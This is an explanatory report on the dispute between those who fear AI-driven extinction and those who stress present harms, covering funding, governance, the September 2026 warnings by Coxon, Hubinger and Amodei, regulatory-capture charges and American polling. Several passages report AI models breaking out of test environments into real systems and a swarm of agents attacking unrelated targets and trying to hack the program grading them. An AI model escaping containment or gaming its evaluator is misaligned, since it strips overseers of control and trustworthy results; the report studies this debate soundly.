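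*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million. That is a lot of money for a young field, but only about one seventy-fifth of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. To show that this funding came at the expense of work on present harms, critics would also need to know how the money would otherwise have been spent. Open Philanthropy also funds work on global health and farm animals, so without the fear of extinction the money might have bought malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software. A proper test would compare spending on AI safety research and on research into present harms before and after 2023, which requires more data than a single total for one funder.

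Any diversion of attention may be easier to find in how researchers spend their time. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell (2025), argue that the widespread emphasis on AGI undermines researchers' ability to set well-motivated goals. But they object to AGI as a goal, and someone who fears AGI could agree with them.

### Are present harms missing from governance?

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "visibility gap" between what researchers know about AI's harms and what governments discuss. Their main examples are the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say gave priority to speculative catastrophes and treated safety as a technical matter. They add that the people AI harms most rarely take part in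 such discussions.

What counts as a risk depends partly on who takes part in the discussion. In one example, a company discovers that its hiring software is racially biased. Campaigners see a threat to people's rights, while the company may mainly see a threat to its reputation.

To show what governments were missing, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers published from 2018 to 2023 and sorted the problems into 14 categories of harm to individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review clearly shows that governments had plenty of research to draw on. It doesn't measure how much of that research they overlooked, because the researchers did not analyse governance documents in the same way. The number of papers also suggests that, at least up to 2023, fear of extinction hadn't stopped people from studying present harms.

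The summit supports the critics' account, since its organisers chose to concentrate on the most advanced models. Other policies of the time fit that account less well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also directed federal agencies to act on discrimination in housing and on AI's effects on workers. The EU's AI Act has rules for models that pose "systemic" risks alongside rules for AI used in hiring and policing. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 essay by Hanna and Bender in Scientific American, points instead to the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden that summer. However, those commitments were weak on everything, including extinction.

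At the Paris summit in February 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, a shift that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) notes with approval. If fear of extinction had been the main obstacle to dealing with present harms, efforts to address those harms should have benefited. But Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order a few weeks earlier, removing its provisions on discrimination along with those on dangerous models. In that case at least, both causes lost to a government that wanted less regulation of AI.

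Legislators who focus on present harms may not focus on the ones the critics have in mind. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term risks it listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, but not the exploitation of data workers or biased decisions. The article argues that neither warnings of doom nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do in poorer countries, and mentions the disinformation that Kenya suffered even before today's language models.

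### The opposite charge

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the reckless course is to dismiss the larger danger. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price compares the editorial to NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, against the advice of engineers who feared that cold would damage its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. As a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone, he suggests that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5%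 is half a million times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times his limit.

The risk of a single flight is only loosely comparable to a risk spread over many years, and the 5% is a rough guess, though Price thinks rough guesses are often all anyone has. His principle is a good answer to anyone who says the risk from AI deserves no thought, but it doesn't determine how much money that risk should get. A critic could accept the principle, fund a few good research groups and spend the rest on present harms.

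Price also doesn't show that concern about bias has held back preparation for catastrophe. Little suggests that concern for data workers caused the most obvious example, the move away from existential risk in Paris. Brookings welcomed that move, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but it warned that measures to protect human safety will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. Someone who expects that to happen within a year or two, as the AI Futures Project does, would say that preparation should start now.

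Price wants the same people to work on both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about AI today may limit the choices available later. He calls the quarrel between the two camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

### What both camps want

People can support several of the proposed measures without deciding how likely extinction is. The March 2023 letter and the reply to it both support watermarks and holding developers responsible for harm. The letter's call for independent audits is compatible with the critics' demand that companies disclose how they build their systems. A duty to report incidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, would cover both a wrongful arrest and an agent that breaks out of a test.

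The two sides have similar positions on building AGI. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of machines meant to do everything, which they say can't be tested properly. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence. A law limiting companies to narrower systems would give both pairs much of what they want, though they would explain its purpose very differently.

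Openness is harder to agree on. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their models' designs and training data. Narayanan complained in 2023 that fear of extinction would lead companies to lock down their models, making security problems harder to fix. But someone who worries about an engineered pathogen, or about rivals racing to build superintelligence, has reason to want some details of these models kept secret.

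## How did the warning reach the news, and why do many commentators distrust it?

In 2023, Gebru and Bender accused AI companies of hiding behind talk of extinction. Three years later, columnists on the left and right made similar accusations in response to a warning that had spread much further than any before it.

### Two letters, a bestseller and a call for a ban

The open letter of March 2023 and the statement of May 2023 made news because of who signed them. Neither was tied to an event that reporters could follow up, and the AI company heads who signed the May statement kept building larger models.

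A second wave came in the autumn of 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. It came out on 16 September and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, endorsed it. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, takes the risk seriously but faulted the book for relying on a sudden leap in capability that it hardly defended. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* ran under the headline *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, which implied that Yudkowsky and Soares were serving the industry they want to shut down.

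On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would not cover other AI, and it would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This went further than the March 2023 letter, which had asked for a six-month pause, and the May 2023 statement, which had proposed no specific measure.

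Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Vatican on AI. This range of signatories makes it hard to call the idea one party's cause, though most of these people have no special knowledge of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not sign.

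### September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted over the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazards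 and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His personal estimate is much more pessimistic than the 5% median among AI researchers, even though theirs had no time limit and covered more than extinction. He added that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

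On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn how to control strong ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things have since changed his mind. The first is that AI is advancing much faster, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which, by his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars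 of damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they had done so.

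Two of Amodei's rivals, Altman and Musk, came out in support of the essay the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the replies. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that competition was no excuse for recklessness. Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

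Other executives objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, without coordinating with anyone. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips AI runs on, said "we don't need any new laws". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, promised a bill to pause AI development.

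### Why this warning spread further

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, so fewer people than that will have read them. Still, by the weekend worry about AI had reached "the office" and "the dinner table", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026).

No single cause explains why the warning reached the news. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in seven weeks earlier had made headlines but had not started a national argument about extinction. Researchers had also resigned from both companies over safety before, and some were better known than Coxon.

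The combination and order of events were new. The break-in gave people something concrete to picture when Coxon wrote about systems that "can hack anything". Then a senior colleague who still had his job publicly confirmed the worst part of the message, though employers usually dispute a departing critic's claims or keep quiet. Four days after the resignation, the head of Coxon's former company was asking for a slowdown, and two of his fiercest rivals agreed. Reporters had a new development nearly every day, whereas each of the 2023 letters had given them one day's news.

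This is a guess based on the sequence of events. Nobody can test what would have happened in September without the break-in or Hubinger's reply, and some commentators think publicists had more to do with the coverage.

### Does alarm sell AI?

A company that says its product might take over the internet by next summer is also saying that the product is extraordinary. The Associated Press noted that sceptics see such warnings as part of a push to make AI seem all-powerful. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want to look powerful that month. As Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

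The marketing theory has trouble explaining why Zuckerberg and Huang, who also have things to sell, play down the danger. If fear of extinction were good for business, Nvidia would have every reason to encourage it, but Huang says market forces are enough. He would lose chip sales in a slowdown, which could explain his position. But if the theory fits both the executives who raise the alarm and those who play it down, their statements can't count as evidence for it.

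Hubinger's admission would also make a poor advertisement. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but few will want to hear that its makers have no plan for controlling the next one. Coxon insisted that his post was not a "marketing stunt", and he reportedly left two months before his shares in the company would have become his. If that is right, he gave up a stake in one of the most valuable companies in the world just before its shares went on sale.

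The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the company heads mean what they say. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each of them believes the other two can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen writes that they are therefore sincerely worried about safety, but even more worried that someone else will win. He suggests ignoring their statements and watching how much money they spend on computing power. The race to invest in it was still intensifying in mid-September.

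That is a good test, but it can't show that the fear is fake. Someone could believe Hubinger's 10% estimate and keep buying chips because they expect a less careful rival to build superintelligence anyway. This was Coxon's complaint about his colleagues. The spending does show that none of these companies had yet given up much for its beliefs.

Since then they have done some of what they promised. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though it can redact confidential material and ask for delays. These are real concessions, and a company interested only in publicity could have stopped at the essay. But a company gives up far less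 by letting inspectors in than by holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one. Google, whose AI chief had called Amodei's direction correct, released four new models that autumn.

### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. A well-known example among economists is the "bootleggers and Baptists" of American prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed one because it removed their legal competition. Critics suspect that in AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the large companies are the bootleggers.

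People with very different politics suspect this. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "regulatory capture" is too kind a term, because big business created these regulations and already controls them.

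The cartel charge targets the second step of Amodei's plan. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Such an agreement could save each company a lot of money, because none would have to outspend the others. It could also keep the companies in their current positions in the race, which Karpf says Anthropic is winning. Amodei presents this as a benefit because developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

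Altman's and Musk's support for the plan doesn't settle whether it would favour Anthropic. They presumably didn't endorse it in order to stay behind, but a company that is behind can also gain when the leader slows down, so their support is consistent with nearly any motive. The plan's first step is easier to judge. Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, meaning the few that build the most advanced models. This would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors but not small start-ups. A company trying to crush small rivals would instead ask for something like an expensive licence for everyone.

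The companies' earlier actions also fit badly with the idea that they want heavy regulation. In 2022, the year before Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI urged EU officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high risk" class, which carries strict duties. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, accuse governments of complicity in the capture.

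A more plausible suspicion is that the companies want rules they can help write. Several proposals from September fit this. Hassabis favours a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves, and expects that the industry would have to fund it. Musk would let competitors examine each other's models for a week or two before release, because he doubts that officials understand the technology well enough. Both ideas have a practical basis, since few people outside the companies have the skills or computers to test these systems. But an inspector paid by the industry has a reason to be lenient. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, himself an industry insider, objected that "a handful of entities" must not control the process.

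This suspicion is the best supported, but it has very little bearing on whether the danger is real. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and Noah wants regulation. Both object to letting the people running the race decide how fast it should go, and that objection is stronger if the danger is real.

### Broken regulators

The journalist Karl Bode thinks the whole story is a misdirection. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, he argues that press obsession with doomsday overshadows "a much deadlier reality: our public interest regulators no longer function". He complains that the coverage left out the words "corruption" and "deregulation". Meanwhile, he argues, companies use automation to weaken organised labour and make it harder for people to get health care.

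Bode expects people to misuse AI, perhaps to develop biological weapons or take down an energy grid, and he accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. But he rejects the idea that software is about to gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger mentioned awareness in the posts that made the news, and the argument from Bostrom to Carlsmith doesn't depend on it, because a system can pursue a goal and resist interference whether or not it feels anything. Bode also says that the people raising the alarm lack the credentials to do so, which is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's job and even harder with Hinton's and Bengio's careers.

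Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, makes a related complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). He calls the fixation on rogue machines the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He thinks such scenarios frighten people without pointing to any realistic change in policy. But he considers it plausible that AI will hack its way out of its container, and in 2024 he predicted, as many of the people he criticises would, that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from a malignant machine.

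Bode's point about the regulators is better supported. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where shortcuts in software make every later change harder. They argue that the US government never properly regulated the markets AI is built on, such as cloud computing, search engines and the trade in personal data, and that it now applies laws written for other industries to AI, with each quick fix making the next one harder. They want Congress to deal with these unresolved problems and set up a new expert agency.

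If they are right, people who fear extinction should be more worried, because a government that never regulated data brokers is unlikely to manage superintelligence. Alarm about extinction can also coexist with neglect of other problems. OpenAI's wish list from that month, as Huamani quotes it, covers testing, cybersecurity, incident reports, national preparedness and ways to track self-improvement, but not health insurance or unions. A legislator who treated the list as complete would miss most of what Bode cares about.

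It's unclear whether the press made that mistake in September, because nobody seems to have counted how many stories were about extinction and how many were about present harms. The study of 400 sentences about AI and danger, described earlier, can't settle the question, because it appeared in 2024 and didn't treat extinction as a separate category.

### Was the alarm organised?

Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, an article on the conservative site PJ Media, argues that an unknown researcher's warning was everywhere at once because somebody arranged it. She quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who says that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". Her other examples include climate change, COVID and the killing of George Floyd. Treating all of these as staged doesn't distinguish real problems from invented ones very well.

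There is better evidence for the narrower claim that Coxon had help. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI himself, at first took the story at face value. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he concludes that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined either company, and picked his moment with help from a network of like-minded people. On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires went further, in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Unnamed sources told the site that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third party. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's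 announcement.

If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about his publicity, which is a reason to check his other claims about himself. Having a publicist would also explain how he got onto so many programmes so quickly. But his fear could still be sincere. Goertzel, who dislikes the campaign, calls Coxon's pessimism "heartfelt", and someone who has believed for years that AI might kill everyone would be likely to hire a publicist. Coxon's warning also relied on the break-in at Hugging Face, which a publicist could not have arranged and which OpenAI had every reason to wish had never happened.

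### People with nothing to sell

Suspicion about motives matters because most people can't judge the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust. A warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when the danger wasn't real. Suppose a company that profits from alarm has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is serious and a 60% chance if it isn't. Its warning should then multiply the odds of serious danger by 1.5. If the figures for a scientist with no stake are 60% and 10%, the scientist's warning should multiply the odds by 6. Someone who initially puts the probability of serious danger at 5% should raise it to about 7% after hearing only the company, or 24% after hearing only the scientist. The inputs are invented, but they show why it is reasonable to discount Amodei's warnings heavily but not to discount everyone's.

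Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 and has warned about extinction ever since. Bengio and Russell, both academics, wanted a pause when Amodei still saw no point in one. In the week Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late", although he was speaking about safety and security in general. The thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey did so anonymously, so they could hardly have been advertising anything.

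Almost everyone in this argument has some stake in it. Bengio runs a nonprofit that needs donors, Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Bode's essay opens with a request for paid subscriptions. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are treated as independent voices, but they have read the same arguments and talked to the same people, so their three warnings don't each multiply the odds by 6. LeCun, who knows the technology as well as they do, thinks they are wrong.

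## What does the public believe, and how much does it matter to them?

Pollsters began asking Americans about the September 2026 warnings almost immediately. Large majorities said that they were worried and that AI companies should slow down. Three months earlier, though, hardly any voters had ranked AI among their most important issues.

### The September polls

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. It asked how big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according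 to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone can believe that Amodei is frightened by what his company is building and still not want him to be in charge of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% did not have much.

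In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. AI researchers gave a similar ranking when a team at University College London asked for their single greatest worry. Still, a third is a large share to worry more about agents than about criminals and hostile states, given that the best-known case of an agent escaping had happened only two months earlier and killed nobody.

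CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about what AI could do for science, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China,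 the Trump administration's main reason for not slowing down.

Support for a pause depends on what other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such a pause, had found just under two-thirds in favour of stopping immediately until developers prove that AI is safe. Some people who support a pause when it is the only restriction offered evidently prefer slowing down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

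### Why one poll finds 73% and another 27%

Polls taken within about a year of each other have produced very different results on whether AI might end humanity. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because the margin of error was 2.2 points in the *Politico* poll and 2.9 in the AP-NORC poll.

The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Yet in a Yahoo and YouGov poll from the autumn of 2025, reported by Android Central, 53% thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity". When YouGov asked about technology in general in early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

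All of these questions raise the idea of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more public awareness of the danger, doesn't mention AI in its question, which asks 300 Americans to name three events that they "believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", starting with the most probable. It counts robots and computers as AI, but not "technology". The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest result ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

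| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| *Politico* and Public First, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Yahoo and YouGov, autumn 2025 | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
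| YouGov, early 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | Three events that could cause extinction | 34% named AI |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to because it asks about concern, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sensibly be concerned. It also asks only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will end it. So the 73% and the 27% don't contradict each other.

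In the *Politico* poll, the share of respondents who see a serious risk is 63% if "moderate" counts as serious and 37% if it doesn't. "Moderate" has no agreed meaning here. For example, the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% would be a low chance of rain but a very high chance of a plane crash.

The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both polls asked what was likely. *The Argument* polled registered voters rather than all adults, but that alone would hardly halve the number, and events in the months between the two polls would, if anything, have raised it. Perhaps people read "destroy humanity" more loosely than "extinct", to include ruined societies or lost jobs. Yahoo also asked about other predictions, and a majority called each of those likely too. For example, 60% expected AI to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% must have expected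 both that and the destruction of humanity. The two are compatible, but some people may call any dramatic prediction about AI likely.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same thing. Of its respondents, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

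People have to compare threats when a poll lists several and limits how many they can pick. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than these three, would leave it out and still count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll.

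The open question doesn't suggest answers to respondents, but it measures what comes to mind rather than what they believe. A respondent who thinks extinction is close to impossible still has to name three ways it might happen. The observatory admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict themselves, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Its participants are also volunteers from Prolific, so calling them the "US public" in its headline is an overstatement.

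Many people probably had no settled opinion on whether AI will kill everyone until a pollster asked, so none of these numbers is the true share of Americans who believe it. It seems safe to say that most would call the danger real, and that a much smaller group, perhaps a quarter, expects the worst to happen. Landymore's "terrified" is too strong a word for most Americans. In the spring, YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of feelings about AI, and 54% chose "cautious" while 47% chose "concerned".

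### Has the public become more worried?

Repeating the same question avoids most of these problems. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would end humanity (42% and 45%). By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

One possible reason is that conservatives take their cue from President Trump, who dismisses the danger. If so, he has kept their worry from rising but has not reduced it, since it has barely changed in three years. The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was much smaller in the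 *Politico* poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

The steepest rise is in answers to the observatory's open question. The share naming AI went from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With 300 people in each survey, chance could easily produce the rise from 12% to 15%. It is unlikely to explain the rise from 24% to 34%, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. The observatory tentatively attributes that rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue agents.

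By contrast, Pew Research Center (2026) surveys of general unease about AI show little change since 2023. The share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, when it was 52%. Fear of extinction could have grown without changing this result, because the question can't register growing alarm in people who were already more concerned than excited. The June 2026 survey also predates the September warnings. In the two years to June 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

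Other polling on everyday AI doesn't show a steady rise in concern either. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. In March, 55% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said so in September, after weeks of headlines about extinction. People seem to judge the AI they use every day separately from superintelligence.

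Americans are also using AI more. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 68% use it for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Worry has grown along with use, which counts against the idea that people fear AI only because they are unfamiliar with it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things".

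### Outside the United States

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Across the five countries, 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

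Pooled figures can hide differences between countries, and Europeans seem more relaxed about AI at work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. They suggest stronger labour protections may partly explain the positive views. American truck drivers have weaker protections, and Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own.

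Worry about AI has been rising in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings. This is some evidence that the increase isn't only a product of American politics.

### Believing it and not caring much

*The Argument*'s poll also asked voters for their top two issues, and 6% named AI. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

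Voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity seem barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. If 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so without prioritising AI, only about 2% do both, which is about 7% of those who expect extinction. Another 4% put AI in their top two issues without expecting extinction, which is about 5% of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes the 7% figure uncertain by several points.

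Some of these people may not literally believe that extinction is likely. If they say so to express that AI is bad news, we wouldn't expect the answer to affect much else. Others may think extinction is likely only in the distant future and put the cost of living first. A voter who can choose only two issues may also care about AI and still name health care and prices. AI researchers showed the same pattern. About half gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, but very few named it as their greatest worry.

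Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, think the danger stays theoretical to people until it affects their own lives. Their evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent for AI would be a crisis.

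This works better for jobs than for extinction. People can see a neighbour lose a job and change their minds in time to protect their own. They couldn't learn from extinction after it happened, although a serious incident short of it might change their minds in the same way. *The Argument*'s poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so the 6% may have grown since.

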